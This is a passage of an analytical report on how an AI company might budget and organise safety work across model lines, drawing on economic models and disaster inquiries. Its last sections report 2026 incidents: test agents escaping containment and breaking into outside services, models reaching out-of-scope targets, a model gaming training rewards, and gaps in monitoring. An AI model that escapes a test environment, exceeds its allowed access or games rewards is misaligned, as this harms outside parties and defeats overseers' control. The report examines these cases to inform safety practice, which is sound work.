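So far the company has had a fixed budget of 10. The best-known model for deciding how much to spend in the first place comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It considers a company that wants to protect one set of information, such as a list of customers. Let *L* be the probability of an attack times the damage from a successful one, and let *v* be the vulnerability, so that the expected loss is *vL*. If the company spends *z* on additional security, the vulnerability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The net benefit is

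[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*.

Each additional dollar achieves less than the one before. The company should stop when the last dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose *L* is $400,000, every attack would succeed, and the first $100,000 of security would halve the vulnerability, with *S* = *v*/(1 + *z*/100,000). The company should spend $100,000, because any further dollar would remove less than a dollar of loss. It then spends 25% of the initial expected loss of $400,000 and accepts the remaining $200,000 of risk.

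Gordon and Loeb examined two broad families of such curves and found that the best investment never exceeded 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. They also found that spending should not always rise with vulnerability. In one family, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the money does more good elsewhere. Suppose *L* is still $400,000 and the curve is *S* = *v*^(1 + *z*/100,000), which belongs to that family. The best investment is then about $47,000 at a vulnerability of 50% but zero at 90%, because even the first dollar would remove only 38 cents of expected loss.

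A later paper, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), applies the model to a company with many databases. The company estimates the value and vulnerability of each one, then keeps adding $1 million wherever doing so would cut the expected loss by at least $1 million. In the example, a breach of either of two databases would cost $100 million. One has a vulnerability of 20% and the other 80%, so the expected losses are $20 million and $80 million. The safer database gets $4 million and the more vulnerable one only $3 million, because the paper assumes that security spending works faster where vulnerability is highest. After $3 million, the vulnerability of the second database has fallen from 80% to 1.25%, and another million would save only about $600,000.

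An AI company could use the same procedure for its model lines, but it should not treat 37% as a ceiling. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructs a curve that meets all the original conditions and requires spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxes one technical condition, the required spending can come arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, if the last dollar of security spending works almost as well as the first, and $90 would eliminate an expected loss of $100, the company should spend the whole $90.

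The model also holds the threat fixed, so attackers cannot respond. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that the original model's recommended investment is generally too low over broad ranges of vulnerability. A defender may even find it worthwhile to invest as much as the full potential loss. The best investment can also jump between everything and nothing as vulnerability changes. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) is an attempt to account for attacks that arrive in bursts, as misuse of AI models probably does when a jailbreak spreads online.

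A coming shift in technology could instead lower the best level of investment, according to *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021), which extends the model to several periods. A company that plans to replace an AI model within weeks has a similar reason not to buy safeguards that work only for that model.

For AI, the most important limits of Gordon and Loeb's model concern which harms it covers. It excludes catastrophic losses, because a company cannot sensibly treat a small chance of ruin as equivalent to its average cost. It also does not cover a single investment that protects several sets of information with correlated risks, as shared monitoring does. Finally, it counts only the company's own losses, whereas most victims of AI misuse would be outside the company. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that the best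 level of spending is higher for society than for the company. The model is therefore reasonable for deciding how much to spend against ordinary fraud, for example, but not against the harms that capability thresholds address.

### A minimum for every line

Allocating money by return can leave a line with nothing. In the invented example, Line C has the second-highest score but receives no money in either the 172 package or the robust one, because its only project is poor value. That would be correct if the estimates were reliable, but if they are wrong, the company is least likely to discover the error in a line with no testing or monitoring.

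A minimum for every line protects against this, but it can waste a lot of money. US homeland security grants guaranteed each state a minimum, and these minimums accounted for 40% of the funds. Quadrifoglio (2021) quotes a 2005 critique by de Rugy, who found no reasoned analysis behind the idea that money should go everywhere because terrorists could strike anywhere. The department made the problem worse by handing out the minimums first and then dividing the rest among all the states, including small ones that already had more than their share. Most grant programmes instead divide the money first and then top up any state that falls short of the minimum.

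Dividing 100 units among the four model lines by their share of total risk gives A 38, B 15, C 28 and D 19. A minimum of 10, applied as a top-up, changes nothing because every line already has more. If each line instead gets 10 first and only the remaining 60 are divided by risk, A receives about 33, B 19, C 27 and D 21. This second method moves money from the two riskiest lines, A and C, to B and D, even though neither was below the minimum.

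A better minimum for an AI company would be a short list of tasks required for every line, such as running a basic capability test and assigning someone to read incident reports. For C, which the company cannot monitor directly, one unit might pay for tracking outside reports of misuse. This would also help show whether attackers leaving B had moved to C.

### A reserve for what nobody has listed

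Every project on the list addresses a risk the company already knows about. But new jailbreaks and unexpected model behaviour appear during the year, after the company has divided its budget. Without a reserve, it has to take staff from other safety work or delay a release to deal with them.

Whether to hold money back also depends on the return. In the full package, the B project removes 36 units of risk for a cost of 2, or 18 per budget unit. If one reserved budget unit could remove 100 units of risk when a new flaw appeared, holding it back would be the better use whenever the chance of such a flaw was above 18%. The reserve also becomes more attractive once the company allows for attackers moving from B to C. In the robust package, D and monitoring cost 8, so the company could spend one of the two remaining budget units on C's minimum and keep the other in reserve.

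Staff are harder to hold in reserve than money, because specialists cannot sit idle and may be impossible to hire in an emergency. The company could give some specialists useful work that they can stop at short notice, such as checking old test results. If nothing urgent has happened by a set date, it can release the reserve to the next project on the list.

### Restricting or delaying a line

Return-based spending sets no score above which a line is too dangerous to offer. Suppose the company caps every line's score at 120. After it funds D and monitoring, B is at 72 and D at 32, but A is still at 140 and C at 150. The A project would lower A only to 126, and the company cannot afford it. Lines that are too expensive to fix get the least money, as in the Gordon-Loeb example with a vulnerability of 90%, so the company needs another way to deal with them.

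The company could limit access to A to approved customers. If that halved attempts from 20 to 10 a year, A's score would fall from 140 to 70. Even if all 10 blocked attempts moved to C and did the average amount of harm there, they would add only 15 to C's score. The restriction would use little of the safety budget, but the company would lose revenue and some legitimate customers would lose a useful tool. The restriction belongs on the project list, with these losses noted beside it, because a company that lists only engineering projects may conclude that it can't afford anything that would help.

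Delaying a release means the model cannot yet harm the public, though it may still do damage inside the company. Delay makes most sense when a cheaper or more effective safeguard is nearly ready, or when specialists will soon finish work on another line. Otherwise, the company will face the same problem when the delay ends.

The company has fewer options for C because it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It can try to reduce the damage, perhaps by warning the makers of software that attackers are targeting. It has to decide whether to restrict or delay C's successor before release, and it can keep that model's weights on its own servers until the expected risk is below the limit.

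## Deciding who sets the priorities: a central office or the model teams

The budgets in the previous section assumed that one person could see every project and spend all 10 units. To work this way, a company needs central priority setting, in which one office ranks the safety work for all model lines and controls the resources for it. Under unit autonomy, each model or product team decides on its own safety work and funds it from its own budget. Economists have long studied a similar choice, usually by asking how a corporation should allocate investment among its divisions.

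### One budget, pooled or divided

A central office with accurate estimates would fund the B project, the D project and shared monitoring, which together would remove 172 units of risk. If the company instead gives each of the four teams 2.5 units of resources, only B's team has enough for a project, and the company removes 40 units of risk. D's project would remove 60 but needs 3 units of resources, and shared monitoring needs 5.

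Dividing the budget in proportion to risk is even worse. A's team gets 3.8 units, B's 1.5, C's 2.8 and D's 1.9, and none of them has enough for anything.

| How the company spends 10 units | Projects funded | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Split by share of total risk | None | 0 |
| Equal split | B | 40 |
| Equal split, but B's team gives its spare half unit to D's | B, D | 100 |
| Central office with accurate estimates | B, D, shared monitoring | 172 |

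The teams could get from 100 to 172 with one more trade, because A's and C's teams together hold the 5 units that monitoring costs. But monitoring does nothing for C, so C's team would rather use A's money for its own project, where the same 5 units would remove 15.

Such a deal can fail even when both sides know it is worth making. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts discuss why in their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). In a game devised by John Nash, two people each demand a share of a dollar, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than a dollar. A player who expects the other to demand the whole dollar gains nothing by asking for less, so both may demand everything and get nothing. Competition nearly eliminates this problem, for instance when a buyer can choose between two suppliers. A's team has little competition to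 use, since D's team would rather keep its money for its own project.

Much of the gap between 40 and 172 arises because the budget is small and the projects are large. With 20 units, each team would get 5. A's team would fund monitoring because it removes 60 from A alone, and the other three would fund their own projects. Together they would remove 187, compared with 201 for a central office funding all five projects. Central control therefore matters most when no single team can fund a useful project.

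A larger budget does not solve side effects on other models. If the B project drives attackers to C, as in the previous section, B's team could truthfully report success even though the company's total risk has risen. A team that answers only for B has no reason to check whether risk has risen elsewhere.

Model teams have an advantage when something changes quickly. In the bad year from the previous section, a published jailbreak raised the harm from B to 252 units a year, or almost 5 a week. If B's team could fix the flaw itself but had to wait three weeks for a central office to release the staff, the delay would cause about 15 units of harm, as much as the whole C project removes. The team is also likely to know things a central office would have to ask about, such as which part of the classifier fails and whether the fix would break something else.

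### Moving resources to the best projects

Jeremy Stein gives the classic argument for central allocation in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997). Unlike a bank, headquarters controls the projects it funds, so it can move money from one to another. Stein calls this "winner-picking" and writes, in a passage that Brusco and Panunzi (2005) quote, that "headquarters' job is to pick winners and losers in this competition". Headquarters can create value this way even if it cannot raise extra money for the company as a whole. In the example, the central office uses the same 10 units as the equal split and removes more than four times as much risk.

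Stein's argument holds only if headquarters has both the authority and the incentive to choose projects well. Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), explain why it should often have that incentive. A chief executive may want to run a bigger company than investors would like, but would still prefer a more valuable company of any given size. A central safety office is less certain to have a similar incentive. If the company judges the office by total risk removed, the office has a reason to move resources to the best projects, but if the company judges it by how many models launch on time, it may favour whichever model line is closest to release.

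Stein's model also implies that headquarters may do better with a small and focused set of projects. An AI company with four model lines meets this condition fairly well if its central office compares safeguards against the same kind of misuse, but less well if the office has to compare a classifier for a public model with containment for an internal research model.

Stein's argument leaves out a drawback of winner-picking. Gautier and Heider (2008), in *The Benefit and Cost of Winner-Picking*, point out that managers make less effort to produce resources if they expect headquarters to give those resources to another division, while managers of the winning divisions are tempted to rely on what others produce. If a model team finds a way to run its monitoring with half the computing power and the central office moves the whole saving to another line, the team has little reason to look for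 further savings. Letting the team keep part of the saving would restore some of the incentive, even if the other line could use the computing power better.

### What it costs to be worth persuading

A central office must also rely on the teams' own estimates. If A's team claims that its project would cut A's risk by 60% when the true figure is 10%, the project appears to remove 120 for a cost of 5, the best return on the list. The office then funds A, B and D, expecting to remove 220, but removes only 20 + 40 + 60 = 120. That is 52 less than with accurate estimates, though still three times as much as the equal split.

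A's team would not have needed to exaggerate that much, since any claim above 36% would have displaced monitoring. An office that could not check the 60% claim should fund A's project only if it thought the claim was more than 52% likely to be true, because it would be giving up a sure 172 for 220 if the claim was true and 120 if it was false.

Milgrom and Roberts call the losses from such behaviour influence costs. They arise when people in an organisation try to sway its decisions for their own benefit. There are three kinds:

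- People spend time on persuasion, withhold information, or choose work that looks good over work that is useful.
- Decision makers act on distorted information and choose badly, as in the example.
- The organisation adopts rules to limit lobbying that would be inefficient if nobody lobbied.

Headquarters cannot credibly promise to ignore all lobbying, which would be the obvious remedy. The people a decision affects are often the ones who know most about it. Once they have supplied useful information, headquarters will want to act on it, and everyone can foresee this. Milgrom and Roberts compare headquarters to the US Congress when the armed forces ask for money. Congress knows that rivalry and personal ambition influence the requests but cannot separate these from real military needs.

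Headquarters can also do harm without any lobbying, since managers may intervene because they feel that managing is what they are paid to do. The conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals in 1980, intending to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year, Houston had lost 34% of its managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Houston had paid key people large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive insisted on the same standard of pay for everyone. Milgrom and Roberts think excessive intervention most likely explains the failure. An AI company that moved its virologists into a central office could similarly lose some of them if it ignored the terms they had agreed to work under.

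Some remedies reduce what people can gain from lobbying. According to Milgrom and Roberts, Japanese firms protected employees from the effects of investment decisions through lifetime employment for key staff, small pay differences within age groups and promotion by seniority. Employees could then take part in decisions with less at stake. An AI company could similarly avoid tying a safety lead's pay or rank to the line's budget.

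Other remedies give units less to lobby for. Some universities make each school live on its own income, so a school gains little by complaining that another has more. The usual drawback of this unit autonomy is that the university also forgoes some worthwhile transfers between schools.

### Subsidies for weak lines

Lobbying alone does not explain why headquarters would misallocate investment, because a chief executive who needs to keep a demanding manager could pay that manager more. Scharfstein and Stein developed a model to explain why the manager might get a larger investment budget instead.

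In their model, a division manager divides working time between running the division and improving the chance of a better job elsewhere, perhaps by speaking at conferences. The manager stays only if

*w* + *γθk*(*I*) ≥ *g*(*r*).

Here *w* is cash pay and *g*(*r*) is the value of the outside job after the manager has spent time *r* seeking it. The middle term is the manager's satisfaction from running the division, which rises with the division's productivity *θ* and investment *I*. In that term, *k*(*I*) is what the investment yields before accounting for productivity, and *γ* is the small share of output that the manager enjoys.

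Managers of weak divisions cause more trouble for two reasons. They get less satisfaction from their present jobs, so they need a larger extra reward to stay. They also lose less by neglecting their work, because an hour of effort in a weak division produces less.

The chief executive then has to choose how to reward the manager of a weak division. Suppose that $100,000 in cash would keep the manager, and that an oversized investment budget would also work but would cost the company $500,000 in lost output. Investors would prefer the cash. But if the chief executive personally enjoys only 5% of output, the bad investment costs her $25,000, while the cash comes from an operating budget that she could otherwise use for her own benefit. She therefore moves investment to the weak division, and the strong division ends up subsidising it.

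This requires an imbalance between the divisions. If the strong division's manager is content, the chief executive can take some investment away from that division without offering anything in return. If both managers are close to leaving, taking investment from one to satisfy the other doesn't help, so she pays both in cash and invests efficiently.

An AI company could misuse safety resources in the same way, by assigning scarce engineers to a declining model line to keep its manager happy, even though they would remove more risk elsewhere. But the flagship might receive the subsidy instead. Scharfstein and Stein acknowledge that managers of strong divisions may find outside jobs more easily, and that their result reverses if this effect is large enough. It could be large in frontier AI, because competitors are likely to want the people behind the best models.

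Evidence from conglomerates is consistent with the theory. Scharfstein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (1998) examined 165 companies that were diversified in 1979. Their weak divisions tended to invest more than independent companies in the same industries, and their strong divisions less. The pattern was more pronounced where managers owned little of the company, as expected if managers' interests differ from investors'. By 1994, only 53 of the companies were still independent and diversified. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to focus on one business, and their investment had become closer to that of independent companies. Since these companies chose to refocus, other changes at the same time could explain part of the improvement.

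An AI company should not use its safety budget to reward managers. The head of the central office should also gain from a fall in total risk, not from good relations with particular teams.

### When coordination needs a centre

Model teams sometimes need to coordinate their choices. Suppose two teams use the same classifier, which is cheaper to maintain if their settings are similar. One team wants it to block 2% of requests and the other wants 4%. If a central office set the rate at the average of what the teams asked for, the first team could get 2% by asking for zero, as long as the second asked for the 4% it actually wanted. The second team has the same incentive to exaggerate in the other direction, so the office learns little about what either team needs.

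*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models this problem with two divisions. Each division's decision should suit its local conditions but also stay close to the other division's decision. Only the local manager knows those conditions, and each manager favours their own division. Nobody can commit in advance to how they will use what others tell them.

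Alonso and colleagues found that headquarters should not necessarily make the decisions, even when coordination is very important. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local conditions and imposes more of a compromise. The managers expect this and exaggerate more. When they make the decisions themselves, a greater need for coordination makes them exaggerate less, because a mismatch would hurt them both and each has more reason to listen to the other.

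In Alonso and colleagues' model, division managers always share more information with headquarters than with each other, because headquarters cares about both divisions. Headquarters can therefore know more about local conditions than one division knows about another, even though it observes nothing itself. But this advantage shrinks as coordination becomes more important, and eventually disappears. Letting the divisions decide can then work better overall, provided the managers' interests are sufficiently aligned and the divisions do not differ too much in size.

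General Motors used such an arrangement in 1923, when its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a technical committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas while the division managers kept their authority. A committee of safety leads could similarly help an AI company's teams agree on, for example, how to describe incidents or test classifiers. It would be less useful for deciding who pays for monitoring in the example, because C's team gains nothing from monitoring however well the others explain their needs. In the model, the divisions also bear the losses from poor coordination, whereas much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders.

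A third option is to let one division decide for the others. According to Alonso and colleagues, this is best when that division has more private information than the others, its manager is not too biased, and coordination matters enough. It might suit model lines that derive from a common parent, as Google's Neon does from Carbon. The parent model's team could decide on safety training for both, and the other team could control the safeguards specific to its product.

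### Firms in the Great Recession

These theories show what can go wrong under each arrangement, but not which problem is larger in practice. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) provide the best statistical evidence in this section. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, they asked whether companies that gave local plant managers more power did better or worse when the recession of 2008–09 began.

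Either result was plausible. Headquarters might be better at hard decisions, such as closing a project that local managers want to protect. But conditions change quickly in a crisis, which makes local knowledge more valuable and makes it harder for headquarters to tell from a plant's results whether its manager chose badly or was unlucky.

Aghion and colleagues used one survey of firms in ten wealthy countries and another of US plants, which they set up with the Census Bureau. Both measured how much authority plant managers had before the recession, so a company's response to the crisis could not affect the measure. They then compared growth in industries the recession hit hard with growth in industries it hit less. They measured the shock partly by changes in exports and partly by how durable an industry's products were, because customers can postpone buying durable goods.

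In the industries that suffered most, decentralised firms outperformed centralised ones in sales, productivity, profits and market value. The advantage was linked to turbulence, as measured by how many products plants added and dropped and by stock market volatility.

Firms were not assigned their structures at random, so another difference between them could still explain the result. To test this, Aghion and colleagues allowed for many other characteristics of firms and industries that could have affected how firms coped with the shock, compared plants with different degrees of autonomy inside the same company, and checked whether the pattern also appeared before the recession. The result held up in all three tests. They claim that decentralisation helped the average firm in bad times, not that it is always best.

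Some safety work at AI companies takes place in similar conditions. A jailbreak can spread quickly, and the team that runs the model may be the first to understand it. This supports letting teams change safeguards without waiting for approval. But Aghion and colleagues measured commercial performance, which does not capture the harm a model team may do to people with no connection to the company if it misjudges a safeguard. The study therefore offers little evidence about who should pay for shared safety work or decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

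### Inquiries after failures

Evidence on safety itself comes mostly from inquiries into disasters. These can trace in detail who knew about a danger and why nobody acted, but they seldom examine similar organisations that had no accident. They are therefore better at showing how an arrangement can fail than how often it does. For example, finding that 80% of organisations that have accidents let local units control safety would not show that local control makes accidents more likely if 80% of all organisations do the same.

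The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. Foam had struck shuttles before, and NASA had come to accept the problem without sufficient engineering justification. The board found that safety staff within the shuttle programme had stayed silent, so they could not provide the "checks and balances" that were their job.

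The board recommended an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's specifications and any waivers allowing departures from them. It also wanted an independent safety organisation with line authority over every level of safety oversight, according to the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now. Board member Stephen Turcotte said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

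Lack of independence may not have been the only problem. Warwick also reported that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. An independent office with too few engineers could have missed the same warnings, so the accident does not show how much a new reporting line alone would have achieved.

After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reviewed BP's five US refineries. Its 2007 report found that BP had given refinery managers substantial discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. BP had also taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe.

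The Baker panel criticised BP's headquarters for doing too much as well as too little. BP had sent its refineries so many initiatives that they overloaded the staff. A central office at an AI company could make both mistakes by giving the model teams long lists of tasks without telling them which dangers they must control.

Congress required the expert panel's 2024 review of Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The review was not strictly an accident inquiry, but the panel was still examining a company because of its failures. It studied documents, surveyed employees and conducted more than 250 interviews, and found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture.

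The panel also looked at Boeing employees who check aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Boeing had changed their management to protect them from interference. The panel considered this an improvement but found that managers could still retaliate against them, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs. A safety specialist's independence therefore depends on who controls their career as well as on their formal reporting line.

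These cases concern whether somebody outside the operating unit could set clear requirements, hear bad news and object. None of them directly compares central with local budgets. They support an independent right to object more strongly than they support having one office choose every project.

### Mixed arrangements

An AI company can split safety decisions between a central office and the model teams. One common-sense division is for the office to set minimum standards, such as the short list of required tasks from the previous section, and for each team to choose what else to do. BP's refineries lacked clear expectations of this kind.

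Fixed standards also give teams less to lobby for. *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1987) argues for limiting managers' discretion over decisions that greatly affect who gets what but otherwise matter little to the organisation. *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (Powell) shows that rigid practices can be the best response to lobbying even when they would otherwise seem inefficient. For example, requiring a basic test for every model line may waste a day on a harmless model, but it avoids a week of arguing over an exemption.

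The minimum standards have to use few resources. If they took one unit per line in the example, the company would have 6 units left, enough for the B and D projects but not for monitoring as well. It would remove 100 units of harm through these projects instead of 172, so the required tasks would have to prevent another 72 to make up the difference. The first sign that minimum standards are failing may be that every team does only what they require. Other signs are a growing number of exemptions, or a line that passes every test while its incidents increase.

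Central funding of shared work solves a different problem. If the office funded monitoring and divided the other 5 units equally, no team would have enough for a project, but the company would still remove 88, more than twice as much as with a fully equal split. If the office instead spent those 5 units on the best projects, B and D, the total would rise to 172.

Setting the money for monitoring aside would also make it harder for A's team to mislead the office. With monitoring already in place, the B and D projects would together remove 84, and A's team would have to claim a cut of more than 60% to beat them, up from 36% without this protection. But a successful exaggeration would be no less harmful. If the team claimed 70% and the office believed it, the company would remove only 102, less than the 120 in the original case.

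Shared work fails when teams do not use it, and the failure is easy to miss. The central office may report that it has finished a monitoring tool while half the model teams have not switched it on, or have built their own versions because the shared one does not suit them. The company should therefore track which teams use the tool and ask the others why they do not. It should also check whose requests the shared staff are working on. If nearly all come from the flagship's team, the other teams are contributing to a tool they cannot use properly.

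A company can also place safety staff in product teams but have them report to the central office. They would see problems early and understand the AI model they work on, and their career prospects would not depend on its launch. The economic model by Alonso and colleagues offers some support for this, because people share more information with someone who cares about the whole company than with another division. Boeing's experience suggests that the central office should also decide the safety staff's pay and promotion.

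This arrangement can fail in two ways. Staff who sit with a team for years may come to share its view of the risks, and their assessments will then rarely differ from the product manager's. If the team sees them as inspectors, it may stop inviting them to meetings, and they will learn about changes only afterwards. A company could look for both problems by recording when embedded staff disagree with a team, how the disagreement ends, and whether the people who raised it later leave or miss promotion. A lack of recorded disagreement is not necessarily a good sign, as NASA's case shows.

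A central office needs much less information to decide whether to stop a release than to control the whole budget. It has to judge whether a particular model is safe enough, but not how best to use every engineer. Giving the office this power also protects against side effects that the model's own team has no reason to consider. Tying the decision to a capability threshold or a limit on the risk score would leave less room for persuasion.

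An office that never stops anything may have excellent teams to supervise, or it may lack the confidence to use its power. The difference should become clear when incidents occur. If they often involve flaws the office knew about before release, it has the right to stop a release but doesn't use it in practice. Frequent conditional approvals are another warning, especially if the conditions remain unmet months later. If most stops come in the last few days before a launch, the office is probably getting involved too late, when a delay is most disruptive and the pressure to approve is greatest.

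This right also has to apply at the appropriate stage for each model line. The office can stop an open-weight model such as C only before its release. D, the internal research model, has no public release, so the office needs the power to stop its use inside the company. A and B run on the company's own servers, so the office could also restrict access to them after launch. The team that runs the model may notice the danger first, so it should be able to pause the model immediately, but the central office should decide whether to resume.

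## How AI companies have organised and moved safety resources

OpenAI and Anthropic each divide safety work among several specialised teams. Neither appears to have a single office that ranks this work across all its model lines and controls the resources for it. Even so, in 2026 both moved large groups of engineers to security work and paused some training.

### Reporting lines

At OpenAI, the safety teams are part of research. In a July 2026 memo seen by WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen placed them under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. In August, an OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

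According to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called allocating computing power the hardest problem at the company and said he leaves the decisions on research to "Mark" and "Jakob", presumably Mark Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Brockman oversees the consumer and enterprise products and the expansion of infrastructure, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. A safety team that wants more processors probably has to persuade the same two people who need them to train more capable models.

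Most of what is known about Anthropic's structure comes from the company itself. According to its research pages, its alignment researchers train Claude to be honest and harmless, test how it behaves, and study the risks of unexpected behaviour. A separate Safeguards organisation builds deployment infrastructure, puts safety mechanisms in place and maintains the rules for users (Anthropic). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* adds that many of the company's safety goals require people in different departments to coordinate across reporting lines. These descriptions don't cover who decides when two departments want the same engineer.

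Even less is known about who divides safety staff among the model lines at Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind has a rule on safety cases, and Meta's open-weight model received extra safety training, but neither fact shows who makes these staffing decisions.

Elon Musk has argued that safety is everyone's job at xAI, which would make a separate department unnecessary. Former xAI staff have contradicted him. Musk is partly right, because the engineer who builds a training environment is often the first person who could notice a flaw in it. In April 2026, Anthropic asked the people who had built its environments to test and fix them. But its engineers had been producing environments faster than the company could check them, and it needed specialised teams to rebuild the review process. It is also unclear who would build a tool that helps every model line slightly if safety is nobody's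 main job.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 after co-founder Ilya Sutskever left. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*. He also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, which fits what unnamed sources told Fortune about the unmet 20% pledge.

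Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* reports that Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for artificial general intelligence, left OpenAI in October 2024, and that Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year later. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned in July.

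Days after Achiam resigned, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving too. His departure followed the reorganisation that put safety under Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes her position as new. In the memo, Chen attributed the change to growing demands on safety, writing that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter.

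The merger could help or harm safety work. Safety staff who work within research can learn about a training run while it is still easy to change. OpenAI also put safety under Glaese, who came from alignment rather than product. But she is now responsible for research progress as well as safety, and the Columbia inquiry found that safety staff inside the shuttle programme had stayed silent. The effect depends largely on whether Jain can take an objection to someone above her own managers.

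The most disputed change became public in August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took responsibility for separate areas, such as biology and cybersecurity.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and pointed to the three research leaders who report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

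In both accounts, each area of risk has its own leader, but the accounts differ on whether those leaders and their staff still form a team. It is also unclear whether anyone lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to staff cuts before OpenAI's planned stock market listing, but Constantin found no sign that anyone had been dismissed.

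Whether somebody compares the areas matters more for allocation than what OpenAI calls the group. Suppose the cybersecurity leader wants four specialists for the flagship, and the biology leader wants the same four to help test a cheaper model. On OpenAI's account, Jain could settle this, but she would need staff who can check both requests and enough authority to move people between the areas. If the Financial Times is right and no shared team remains, she may have to rely on each leader's own estimate. A list of full-time preparedness staff, showing who controls their time, would resolve most of the disagreement between the two accounts.

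### Models in testing

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on their ability to carry out cyberattacks escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The safeguards on OpenAI's released products did not cover this test. Its monitoring did not reliably cover the test either, because OpenAI had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, and did not monitor all other runs that used tools.

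Switching safeguards off for a test helps evaluators see what a model can do, but it also makes harm more likely if the model gets out of the test environment. OpenAI later simulated the incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A test with reduced safeguards therefore needs stronger containment and monitoring than a released product.

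Anthropic had the same gap. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models, again without cybersecurity safeguards, had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside evaluator's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It also admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the way the environment was set up.

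### Engineers moved and training paused

The companies moved engineers at different times and have given different amounts of detail.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved | About 150 product engineers, as well as some researchers | A quarter of production engineers |
| When | From early April 2026, before the July incidents | By early September 2026 |
| New work | Security, reliability and privacy for the engineers; safeguards and security for the researchers | Securing OpenAI's own systems |
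| Work that stopped | Development of most new product features, and some research | Brockman did not say |
| Condition for return | Strict criteria for each team, which most had met by early summer | Brockman gave none |

The figure for OpenAI comes from Brockman in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He did not describe the move as temporary or say when it began. It is unclear whether OpenAI's move or Anthropic's was larger, because Brockman gave a share and Anthropic gave an absolute number.

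Anthropic transferred 150 engineers as part of a security push that began before the July incidents, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* correctly reports. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* wrongly presents the transfer as one of the changes that followed the incidents. Anthropic's security team started the push because the company's models had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because staff were using far more autonomous agents. Security took precedence over other work, including research where necessary, which makes this the clearest known example of an AI company setting priorities centrally.

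Anthropic also interrupted training before July. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, after the model learned to earn rewards without completing its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating. It returned them to use only once they were fixed. After the July incidents, it paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped higher-risk training for several weeks.

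After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

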